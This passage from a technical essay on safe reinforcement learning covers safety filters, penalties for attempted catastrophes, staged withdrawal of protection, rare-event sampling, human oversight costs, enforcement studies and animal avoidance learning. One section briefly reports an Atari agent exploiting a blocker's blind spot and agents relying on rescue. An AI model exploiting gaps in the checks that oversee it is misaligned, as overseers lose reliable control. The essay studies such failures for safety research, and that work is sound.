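The penalty that did well on its own applied whenever the robot approached too fast, so the robot could learn from near misses without crashing. That result doesn't show that penalising disasters themselves would work equally well. The variant with neither the filter nor this penalty is closer to learning from disasters, since it lost 1 point of reward for each collision. It succeeded only about half the time, but its collision penalty was very small.

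Training with the filter alone was worse than training with no protection. The filtered robot could rely on the filter to steer it around obstacles without being directly penalised, whereas the unprotected robot had some collisions to learn from. The µRTS agents also made many errors once the mask they had trained with was removed, but they still did useful work.

Even when a policy was trained with both the filter and the penalty, removing the filter increased failures from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. That rate may be acceptable for a navigation task, but it is far too high for a catastrophic action. The approach also worked in demonstrations on a real humanoid robot. With no filter running, the robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps. A policy trained without the filter and penalty caught its feet on those steps.

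### When several robots share a space

A penalty that works for one robot may not be enough for a team. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained robots behind a joint filter and then removed it. Robots trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm, and no penalty for the filter's interventions collided in 98 per cent of episodes.

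Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this partly to silent filtering, which can credit an unsafe choice with the good result of the action that replaced it. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to handle them.

Their remedy is to train the policy to imitate the filter. The policy learns from the actions that actually took effect, so it never learns to associate an unsafe choice with a safe result. The software also generates states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's action in each and trains the policy to copy it, without having to put the robots in those states. This is an alternative to penalising attempts, but it requires a filter that can choose good actions in states the robots haven't visited.

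The table compares this method with CBF-RL's combination of filter and penalty. It shows the percentage of episodes with a collision after the filter was removed, for robots that could sense only their surroundings.

| Team and obstacles | Control | Filter and penalty | Imitating the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | Velocity | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | Acceleration | 2.7 | 0.0 |
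| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | Velocity | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | Acceleration | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | Velocity | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | Acceleration | 44.0 | 0.0 |

The 4.7 per cent in the fifth row looks better than it is, because none of the robots in that row reached its goal. In every setting, more than 93 per cent of the robots that imitated the filter reached their goals. Acceleration control is harder because a moving robot can't stop immediately.

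These results come from the developers of a competing method, and CBF-RL was designed for single robots. The results still show that avoidance learned from a penalty can weaken badly when the task becomes more complex. Imitation is also imperfect. Even with no collisions in 1,800 episodes, its true collision rate could be as high as about 0.17 per cent. When the robots could observe the whole scene, the imitation method had collisions in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

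For robots that control their velocity, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that imitation errors don't build up over time. If the policy never exceeds the filter's limit on approach speed by more than ν, a robot that starts outside the safety margin can enter it by at most ν/α. If α is 1 per second and ν is 0.05 metres per second, the robot can enter by at most 5 centimetres, so a 10-centimetre margin would prevent a collision. The guarantee depends on how the policy behaves in the states the robot reaches, so the invented training states need to resemble them.

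### The case for a permanent block

Many designers of filters would never remove one. The usual reason, given in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), is that the filter makes the final action safe but doesn't guarantee that the policy behind it is safe. SAILR and imitation of the filter are attempts to guarantee the safety of the policy itself, but both depend on how well the agent has learned, whereas a working filter doesn't.

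Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the best performance the agent can achieve. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An action is safe here if the system can still avoid failure for ever afterwards. For perfect filters, this proof counters the common objection that a permanent filter makes the agent less capable.

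The proof compares two sets of policies:

- Any safe policy behaves in the same way with the filter as without it, because the filter never changes its actions. The best safe policy is therefore still available to an agent behind the filter.
- Any policy behind the filter produces safe behaviour. The agent therefore can't earn more than the best safe policy.

The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in training is also within ε of it in use, as long as the same filter stays on. A standard algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it, even if the agent has no information about the filter. The theorem assumes that the environment and the filter don't change, that rewards are bounded and that every run starts in a safe state.

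Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. One filter simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then followed a safe fallback policy. It allowed no violations across five training runs of each task, and agents trained with it matched or exceeded the returns of agents trained without a filter.

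*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters, each can learn a strategy that no safe opponent can exploit. The theorem doesn't cover opponents willing to play unsafely. In the experiments, four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In simulation, policies trained and used with the same filter won more often than those from eight other safe-RL methods.

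If the filter will stay on, the agent should train with it. In *FAITH*, a task policy trained without the filter's effects earned less reward when the two were combined, because it hadn't adapted to the filter, and it tended to propose more unsafe actions. The robot in CBF-RL had the opposite problem, because it had adapted to a filter that was later removed. Training with a silent filter therefore prepares an agent well for working with a filter but poorly for working without one.

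An agent may also come to need a filter less while the filter is still in place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained an agent to steer a drifting car, and the filter made heavy corrections early in training and few by the end. This evidence comes from three example episodes, and fewer corrections don't establish that the agent would be safe without the filter.

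### What can go wrong with a permanent block

The optimality theorem depends on a perfect filter, which is hard to build. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method works only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, but their test environments had more than 40 observed variables, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version relied directly on a network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than with no filter. The version that simulated the future did better, partly because it could always fall back on stopping the car, whereas a humanoid robot in mid-stride has no equally simple way to reach a known safe state.

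An agent that treats an imperfect filter as part of the environment can also learn to exploit the filter's errors. The Road Runner agent did this when it found a way to die that the blocker didn't recognise.

A filter can also take too much computation to run. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per decision for a joint filter covering 20 robots, about a third of the time available. Their trained policy needed 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The filter has to consider every pair of robots, and the number of pairs grows from 190 with 20 robots to 4,950 with 100. It also needs every robot's position and proposed action, which robots with only local sensors can't provide. *CBF-RL* gives similar reasons for removing the filter from a humanoid, which has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position.

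These problems are reasons to teach the agent to avoid the action even if the block will stay in place. With a perfect filter, penalising attempts needn't reduce the best achievable return, because the best safe policy never triggers the filter and so never incurs the penalty. In practice, the penalty may make the agent stay further from the limit than necessary, since random exploration near the limit would keep triggering the filter. But if the filter later fails, an agent that seldom attempts the catastrophic action is much less likely to cause a disaster.

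The argument has an exception when the block can do something the agent can't. If an overseer can lift a robot out of danger, the agent may earn more reward by getting into danger and waiting for rescue than it could alone. Penalising rescues then does reduce the agent's best return, but it also discourages the agent from relying on help that may not always be available.

### Withdrawing the block in stages

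In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) used an automated teacher to protect an agent during training. The teacher chooses at each stage from a fixed set of interventions, each of which moves the agent to a safe state when it gets into danger. This resembles teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult close behind, and finally alone. The method assumes that no interventions will be available after training, for example because they depend on motion-capture equipment in a laboratory.

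An intervention earns the agent no reward, and the teacher limits how many the agent may need on average. If the agent exceeds this limit, the learning algorithm penalises it and raises the penalty until it needs fewer interventions. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a policy within the teacher's limits will also meet the original safety limit without the teacher, provided that the permitted interventions and permitted failures add up to no more than the original limit. The sum covers the worst case, in which every former intervention becomes a failure once the teacher is removed.

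One experiment tested two kinds of rescue in a grid with dangerous lakes. A soft reset moved the agent back one step, and a hard reset returned it to the start. With soft resets alone, agents found the goal but stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would have ended a real run. With hard resets alone, they didn't explore enough to reach the goal. The best curriculum used soft resets first and hard resets later. This kept the protection equally strong throughout training while making later rescues more like failures.

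The team also trained agents to land a spacecraft on rugged ground. A "narrow" intervention kept the craft close to a route to the landing pad, and a "wide" one gave it more room. The results below are averages for ten agents per method, tested without interventions.

| Interventions in training | Failures in training | Failure rate in the test | Success rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |
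| Narrow | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Wide | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |

Agents that had failed once or twice in training were nearly as safe as agents that had failed more than 1,200 times. The agents trained in stages failed less often with noisier sensors (10.5 per cent against 11.8) and slightly more often with a simpler network (6.6 per cent against 6.1). This is good evidence that an agent can learn about as much from rescues as from real failures, if it is penalised for them and the protection changes at the right time. But every method left a failure rate of at least 6 per cent, so none produced reliable avoidance.

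The count of training failures also leaves out failures during the search for a good sequence of interventions. In that search, the teacher trained a series of agents and scored each one by running its finished policy without protection, and some of those test runs would have failed. The team could reuse the resulting curriculum for agents with different sensors or networks, so one search can serve several agents, but someone still has to find the first curriculum in a simulator or another place where failures are acceptable.

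More recent methods adjust the block continuously. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a racing car learns on the track, and a filter ends the run if the car points too far away from its reference route. The filter allows a slightly larger angle after each clean lap and a smaller one after the car crosses the edge of the track. This is practical because the track has a run-off area before the barriers, so the filter can adjust after a mistake that isn't yet a disaster.

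Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) relax a block for a different reason in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their software starts with the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The initial block is cautious, and the software recalculates it as it collects data, usually every 1,000 episodes. An action may become available because the data show that it is safe, whether or not the agent has become more skilful.

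The block made a large difference in two of the five test environments. In one, agents chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a small risk at every step. In the other, they collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull them in. For agents trained with a penalty but no block, 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe on the roads and 99.2 per cent near the well. With the adaptive block, the rates were 0 and about 4 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues explain that, without the block, frequent rewards outweighed even a strong penalty.

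Because the adaptive block was more cautious, agents using it near the gravity well earned an average of 8.3, compared with 19.9 for agents whose block used the true probabilities. Both groups had similar rates of unsafe episodes. The block also failed when it didn't look far enough ahead. The roads took 100 steps, and when the block looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, agents took the risky road and the rate of unsafe episodes returned to 40.1 per cent.

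A cautious block can also stop the agent from collecting data that would show an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the block when it explores at random, which it does in 5 per cent of its steps. When they made exploration obey the block, agents in two environments missed better routes. Exploring outside the block is reasonable if an occasional failure is tolerable, but if the action is catastrophic, the designer has to find out how dangerous it is without letting the agent try it.

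## Learning from disasters that almost never happen

An agent that is free to try a dangerous action may still not find out how dangerous it is, because the action usually does no harm. If a risky action ends in disaster once in 10,000 tries, the chance of seeing no disaster in n tries is

(1 − 1/10,000)^n.

If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each time it is tried, an agent has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster in 1,000 tries and about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 10,000. It needs roughly 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

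### One huge penalty in an average

In the three-action task, the disastrous action earns 2 and the safe one earns 1. If disaster follows the action only once in 10,000 tries, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 to bring the action's average reward below the safe one's. With a penalty of 50,000, the average is 2 − 5 = −3. The table shows the values a learner would estimate by averaging the rewards it had seen.

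| Disasters seen | Probability after 1,000 tries | Average reward | Probability after 10,000 tries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 2 | 36.8% | 2 |
| One | 9.0% | −48 | 36.8% | −3 |
| Two | 0.5% | −98 | 18.4% | −8 |
| Three or more | Under 0.1% | −148 or lower | 8.0% | −13 or lower |

After 1,000 tries, nine learners in ten rate the action at 2, twice as good as the safe one. The others rate it at −48 or worse, and none is near the true value. The reward from a single try has a standard deviation of about 500, so the standard error of the average after n tries is about 500/√n. Reducing that to 1 takes 250,000 tries, including about 25 disasters. A penalty ten times larger would make the standard error nearly ten times larger, and learners that have yet to see a disaster would learn nothing from it.

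Q-learning with a fixed step size has a further problem because it gives recent outcomes more weight. With α at 0.1, one disaster takes the estimate from 2 to −4,998, and the agent then chooses the action only when it explores. Each harmless try moves the estimate a tenth of the way back towards 2. After 81 harmless tries the estimate is above 1 again and the agent returns to the action, usually long before the next disaster, which is on average 10,000 tries away. If the agent explores in 10 per cent of its choices, those 81 tries take about 2,400 choices. This kind of relapse can happen even with a lookup table instead of a neural network. An agent that had stopped exploring would go on avoiding the action after its one bad experience. A much smaller step size would also keep the disaster in the estimate for longer, but it would slow the rest of the agent's learning.

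Pooling experience helps more. If a thousand agents each make 1,000 tries, about 905 of them see no disaster, but together they see about 100. That is enough for a fair estimate if they all learn from the same data, but those 100 disasters have to happen first. Shperberg and colleagues' ten agents gained in a similar way from sharing one table of mistakes.

### How long a human would have to watch

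If a human blocks the disasters instead, rarity costs the human time. Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time needed to collect training data for a classifier that will take over the blocking:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time the human needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempts needed to train the classifier. In Pong, the human needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and 120 attempts were enough because the forbidden zone was so simple. The total is a little over four hours of human time.

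The figure was so low because the agent was still bad at avoiding the zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. They might still have wanted a blocker for such an agent, since avoidance learned in one game may not carry over fully to a similar one.

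When catastrophes come late in a game, people also have to watch the agent for a long time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, Saunders and colleagues expected an agent to need perhaps 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that contain ledges. They estimated that watching it would take a year or more. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

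An agent that learns quickly from penalties can therefore make its overseer's job longer. As one remedy, Saunders and colleagues propose an agent that seeks out catastrophes early in training, while a human is there to block them. If one observation in ten were an attempt, collecting the 120 examples would take 16 minutes. A silent block might also lead the agent to produce more examples, since it gives the agent less reason to stop trying. Either way, the attempts have to resemble those that later agents will make, or the blocker may miss some, as the first Road Runner blocker did.

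Saunders and colleagues also suggest calling the human only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. This saves the most human time where danger is rare, but the program that decides when to call must detect every new kind of catastrophe, which is close to the problem the human was there to solve.

### Making disasters common in a simulator

Disasters in a simulator harm nobody, and a designer can make them as frequent as the learner needs. The agent would then overestimate the danger, unless the learning rule corrects for the altered frequency. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, do this with *importance sampling*, which draws the interesting cases more often than they really occur and gives each a smaller weight. If ε is the true probability of the rare event and ε̂ its probability in the simulator, the weights are

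- ε/ε̂ when the rare event happens
- (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) when it does not.

Suppose the simulator causes a disaster in half of all tries of the risky action. A disaster then has a weight of 0.0002 and a harmless try a weight of about 2, so the weighted rewards are roughly −10 and 4, which average to the correct value of −3. The standard deviation of a single try falls from 500 to 7, so about 50 tries give the precision that would otherwise take 250,000.

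Simulating disasters in half of tries is a guess, and the algorithm of Frank and colleagues improves on it during training. It sets the simulated rate, ε̂, to the rare events' share of the total value, ignoring signs. In this example, disasters contribute 5 and ordinary rewards 2, so the simulator would produce a disaster in about 71 per cent of tries.

In the larger test, a program built and maintained a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days, and in a network without spare routes a single failure cut off traffic and brought heavy penalties. The new algorithm raised the rate to about one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the estimate from ordinary learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure. In a smaller test with randomly generated problems,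 ordinary learning did worse than the new algorithm even with 2,300 times as many steps of experience.

The method relies on assumptions that often fail for catastrophic actions. The designer must know the true probability of disaster. If the designer believed that the risky action ended in disaster once in 100,000 tries instead of once in 10,000, the expected penalty would be 0.5 instead of 5, and the agent would learn to take the risk. Frank and colleagues also assume that the event happens regardless of what the agent does at that moment, like a gust of wind that overturns a robot. They only estimate the value of an already chosen policy. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same kind of weights in Q-learning, so that an agent managing computing services learns which actions to choose given the risk of rare failures.

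If an action is unacceptable under any circumstances, a designer could leave out the correction. The agent would then act as if disasters were common. It would overestimate the risk, but an overseer who wants to prohibit the action doesn't need an accurate estimate. Lipton and colleagues' fear network also trains on danger far more often than the agent encounters it.

Newer methods use oversampling to test a finished policy, since ordinary testing needs very many trials to show that failures are rare. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a second program to steer the simulation towards failures based on the current state, and then correct for the steering. On a control task, their method estimated the failure probability more accurately than several earlier methods.

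Long tasks make the correction unreliable because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. A hundred steps weighted 1.1 each give a run a weight of about 13,800, so a few runs can dominate the average. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), which studies delays in queues, reviews literature reporting that weighting the states a system visits, instead of its whole history, can substantially reduce the variance of this average. None of these methods can reveal a disaster that the simulator leaves out.

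### People who learn about risks by sampling

People make a similar mistake when they learn about a risk only from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between two gambles for small amounts of real money. Each student faced three of six such problems. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, and then chose one to play for money.

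The problem most like a rare disaster offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the description, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had sampled the outcomes. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people give rare outcomes less weight when they learn about them by experience.

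Students typically drew only about 15 times before deciding, or about seven times from each button. A loss with a 10 per cent chance on each draw fails to appear in seven draws 48 per cent of the time. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more, as the second half of each student's draws predicted 75 per cent of the choices and the first half predicted 59 per cent.

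Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, deny that this shows a special way of weighing rare events. According to prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had actually seen, most choices fitted the theory. In their own replication with 46 students, the students' probability estimates closely matched the frequencies they had seen (median correlation 0.97). On this view, students took the gamble because their samples contained too few losses, and they would have been cautious enough if they had seen more losses.

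The dispute has continued. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. The gap between choices from description and choices from experience has been found in more than one group of students. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe more than a decade of research in which the two kinds of choice differed systematically.

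Fox and Hadar's explanation carries over to artificial agents because it is purely statistical and applies to anything that learns from samples. The recency effect has a counterpart in the fixed step size of a Q-learner. People also exaggerate small probabilities they *read* about, but an agent that learns only from rewards has no equivalent bias, since no one has described the risk to it. Agents can draw millions of samples where a student stops at 15, but this only moves the problem to rarer events. On average, a one-in-10,000 event occurs as often in 15,000 draws as a one-in-ten event does in 15.

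### Frequent small penalties and rare large ones

An overseer with limited resources can choose between frequent checks with small fines and rare checks with large ones. For someone who knows the odds and cares only about the average, a fine of 10 for half of all violations is equivalent to a fine of 100 for one in 20, since both average 5 per violation. But after seven violations, the chance of never having been fined is less than 1 per cent under the first policy and 70 per cent under the second.

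In *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) compared frequent small fines with rare large ones in four studies with 816 students and online participants. Participants could repeatedly earn more money by reporting a false result. According to the American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), nobody checked the answers in the first stage, and in the second the researchers checked a random sample and fined each false report they found. Each group faced only one of the two policies.

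With the expected cost held equal, frequent small fines reduced violations more than rare large ones. The advantage was greatest among participants who had cheated most in the first stage, and it remained when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. It was larger when inspections were rarer, and it disappeared when even the lower of the two inspection rates was moderate. Small samples would produce this pattern, because almost everyone encounters a moderately frequent fine. Where fewer than 10 per cent of violations led to a fine, raising that share by a few percentage points drastically reduced violations.

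Evidence from road safety supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, drink-driving increased somewhat after the Netherlands substantially raised its penalties in 1992, probably in part because the police enforced the law much less. New South Wales doubled its penalty in 1998, and drink-driving didn't fall there either. Many other things affect how much people drink and drive, so these before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of penalty severity.

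A reward-maximising agent with unlimited data would treat the two fines in the example as equal, but a learning agent would not, because the rare fine makes the reward vary more. The learning agent would need 19 times as many violations to estimate the average penalty equally well. Clipping further weakens the effect of severity, because it removes most of a large penalty and leaves a small one intact.

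If an overseer can recognise the risky action itself, it can penalise every try instead of waiting for one to go wrong. A penalty of 5 on every try gives the same average penalty as 50,000 on one try in 10,000, and a value learner can discover it on the first try. *CBF-RL*'s penalty for moving too fast towards an obstacle worked this way. The approach depends on a reliable detector, because the agent must still learn from rare disasters in any situation where the detector misses the action.

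### A fine that made parents later

Penalties that are frequent and certain do not always reduce the behaviour they target. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

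| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high for the four weeks after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they can't distinguish between them with their data. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually do something serious, such as excluding the child. They learned from the small fine that nothing worse was coming, and the fear did not return when the fine ended. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had treated the teacher's extra time as a favour that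 they should not abuse, but once it had a price they felt free to buy it, and they still saw it as something for sale when the price fell to zero.

The finding may not be general. In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) surveyed online participants about a similar situation. Participants expected to be late less when there was a fine, and they went back to their original answers once it was removed. The survey measured expected rather than actual lateness, so it doesn't refute the field study. But neither study found that a fine reduced lateness after it was removed.

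A French town had more success with a different kind of fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that late collections at the 32 children's centres in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town began fining late parents. The fine rose with the delay and with the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Parents had helped design the scheme, and the town justified it by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused the staff. There was no comparison group. The threat of exclusion fits the information explanation, and the appeal to the staff's interests fits the social-norms explanation, so this case doesn't decide between them either.

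An ordinary RL agent does not treat an action as a favour that a fine could turn into a purchase. A penalty simply reduces its reward, so adding one while everything else stays the same can only make the action less attractive. The explanation from information has a closer counterpart in RL, because an overseer may replace a severe penalty with a mild one. Suppose the risky action earns 2 and the safe action earns 1, and the overseer has been ending one in ten of the runs in which the agent takes the risky action, which loses the agent 100 in reward. The risky action is then worth −8, and the agent avoids it. If the overseer instead applies a penalty of 0.5 every time, the action is worth 1.5, and an agent that still explores will learn to take it. Removing that penalty later raises the action's value to 2, so the agent will keep taking it.

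## Why avoidance can outlast the danger

A learner finds out that a penalty has ended only by taking the penalised action again. If it has stopped taking that action, it can keep avoiding a danger that no longer exists. Psychologists observed this problem in laboratory dogs in the early 1950s, and some of their explanations closely resemble the algorithms now used to train RL agents.

### The dogs that kept jumping

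In the shuttle box, an animal at first jumps the barrier between the two chambers only after the shock has started, which psychologists call escape. Later it jumps when a warning signal, such as a buzzer or a light, comes on, and so avoids the shock. In most versions the jump also turns the signal off.

*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment of this kind with dogs, which Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne reported in 1953. Once the dogs had learned to jump, the researchers repeatedly sounded the buzzer without a shock, which usually reduces fear of a signal. The dogs kept jumping when the buzzer sounded, long after the researchers had switched off the shock device for good.

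*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a stranger result from rodents. At first the animals could not escape, and a shock came about 10 seconds after the light. The experimenters then opened the way to the safe side and turned off the shocks at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although staying was now harmless. They kept jumping, and stayed past the time when the shock used to come only after about 270 trials.

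People can behave similarly. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Labrenz, Woud and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on pain in which volunteers kept up their avoidance after it had stopped being useful. In some cases the avoidance even increased their fear and their sensitivity to pain.

### Mowrer's answer: the animal escapes its fear

A rat presses a lever more often if pressing brings food, but when a dog jumps in time to avoid a shock, nothing follows. *Safety out of control* (2016), a review of dopamine's role in defence, points out that shocks are absent nearly all the time, so it is hard to see how their absence could strengthen the jump in particular. The behaviourists who dominated psychology when these experiments were done also objected to explaining behaviour by an event that had not happened.

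One early attempt to solve the problem treated avoidance as a reflex. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs flexed a leg at a signal that had come before a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome. But Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, whereas an avoidance response cancels the shock. This difference suggested that animals avoiding a shock were also learning from the consequences of their actions.

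Orval Mowrer's *two-factor theory* explains the jump by a consequence that does happen, a drop in fear. First, the buzzer comes before the shock often enough that the buzzer alone frightens the dog. Then, when the dog jumps, the buzzer stops or is left behind, and the resulting drop in fear rewards the jump. On this theory, the dog is escaping the buzzer, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

The theory fits the standard procedure well, but it does not easily explain why avoidance persists. Whenever the dog jumps in time, it hears the buzzer and gets no shock, and fear fades under those conditions. As the fear fades, the reward for jumping should fade too, and the dog should slow down and stop. But the dogs in the 1953 experiment still jumped after a treatment meant to remove their fear.

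Krypotos and colleagues list further difficulties:

- Rats learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no warning signal, so there is no obvious signal to fear or to escape.
- In the wild, an animal's first meeting with a predator may be its last, which leaves no chance to learn from the experience.
- People can avoid things that have never hurt them. In one experiment, volunteers learned to group arbitrary symbols and then received shocks after one symbol in a group. They also pressed a button to avoid shocks when they saw other symbols from that group.
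- Patients in exposure therapy, who face what they fear, improve about equally whether they end a session with high or low fear. If a drop in fear rewarded escape, leaving while still afraid should have made them worse.

Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, written for a textbook on learning, gives two replies that defenders of the theory made to some of these objections. The first is that the passage of time can serve as the warning signal when shocks come at regular intervals. The second is that fear can be an inner state or expectation, which an animal may have without showing it. The second reply reconciles the theory with the dogs that looked calm, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter can no longer count a lack of visible fear as evidence against it.

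### Fewer shocks, or the expectation of none

Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline explained avoidance without appealing to fear. In their account, a lower rate of shocks rewards the response. Suppose shocks arrive at random nine times a minute, and pressing a lever lowers the rate to three a minute until the next shock. A press doesn't turn off any signal, and a shock may follow it immediately. The only dependable benefit is that the average wait for the next shock rises from about 7 seconds to 20. Animals do learn to respond when they gain only a lower shock rate, which the Oxford summary lists among the challenges to Mowrer.

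This account can also explain why avoidance persists. An animal has to know the shock rate when it doesn't jump to discover that jumping no longer lowers it. An animal that jumps every time gets no shocks before or after the experimenter turns them off. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* makes this point about Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain that becomes nearly perfect at avoiding shocks.

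The rodents that began jumping after the shocks had ended are harder for the shock-rate account to explain, because none of their jumps prevented a shock. A supporter of that account could answer that the shocks stopped just when jumping became possible, so the animals had reason to connect the two. Mowrer's theory can explain the jumping without this coincidence, since the light still frightened the animals and jumping took them away from it.

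Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that the dog learns to expect no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays. It jumps because it prefers no shock. An expectation changes only when events contradict it, and a dog that always jumps keeps finding that jumping leads to no shock but never finds out whether staying still leads to one. The dog can therefore keep jumping after its fear has disappeared.

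Of the three accounts, this one explains the dogs' persistence most directly. But it also predicts that a dog that stays beside the buzzer and receives no shock will learn that staying is safe and stop jumping. If any dogs in the 1953 experiment stayed put during the fear treatment, their later jumping counts against the theory. The theory also explains little about how quickly an expectation should change, which matters for rodents that slowed down over hundreds of trials.

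### The same ideas as a learning rule

An *actor-critic* agent has two parts. The critic estimates how good each state is, and the actor holds a preference for each action. Both learn from the same number, the *prediction error*:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) the critic's value for the state the agent was in and V(s′) its value for the state the agent reached. (Discounting is left out here.) If δ is positive, things have turned out better than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its estimate for the earlier state and the actor raises its preference for the action.

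This explains how an animal can learn to jump without receiving a reward. Suppose the critic has learned from shocks to value the signal at −10, the safe side is worth 0, and the effort of a jump counts as a reward of −1. The first jump then gives δ = −1 + 0 + 10 = 9. This is positive because a predicted harm has gone, and the actor learns from that as it would from food. The table follows an animal that jumps on every trial after this, with the actor and critic both learning at a rate of 0.1. The preference for staying remains at 0, and the softmax formula turns the two preferences into probabilities.

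| Jumps so far | Critic's value for the signal | Prediction error on the next jump | Preference for jumping | Chance of staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 10 | −4.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 0.28% |
| 20 | −2.1 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 0.037% |
| 50 | −1.05 | 0.05 | 8.95 | 0.013% |

After 50 jumps, the signal's value is only slightly lower than the effort of jumping alone would make it, so in Mowrer's terms the fear has almost gone. Yet the preference for jumping is at its highest. The actor changes only when the outcome differs from the critic's prediction, which now seldom happens. In this model, unlike in two-factor theory, fear is needed to build the habit but not to maintain it. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (2014) notes that actor-critic models also share features with expectancy theories, because the actor chooses among responses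 according to their predicted long-term results.

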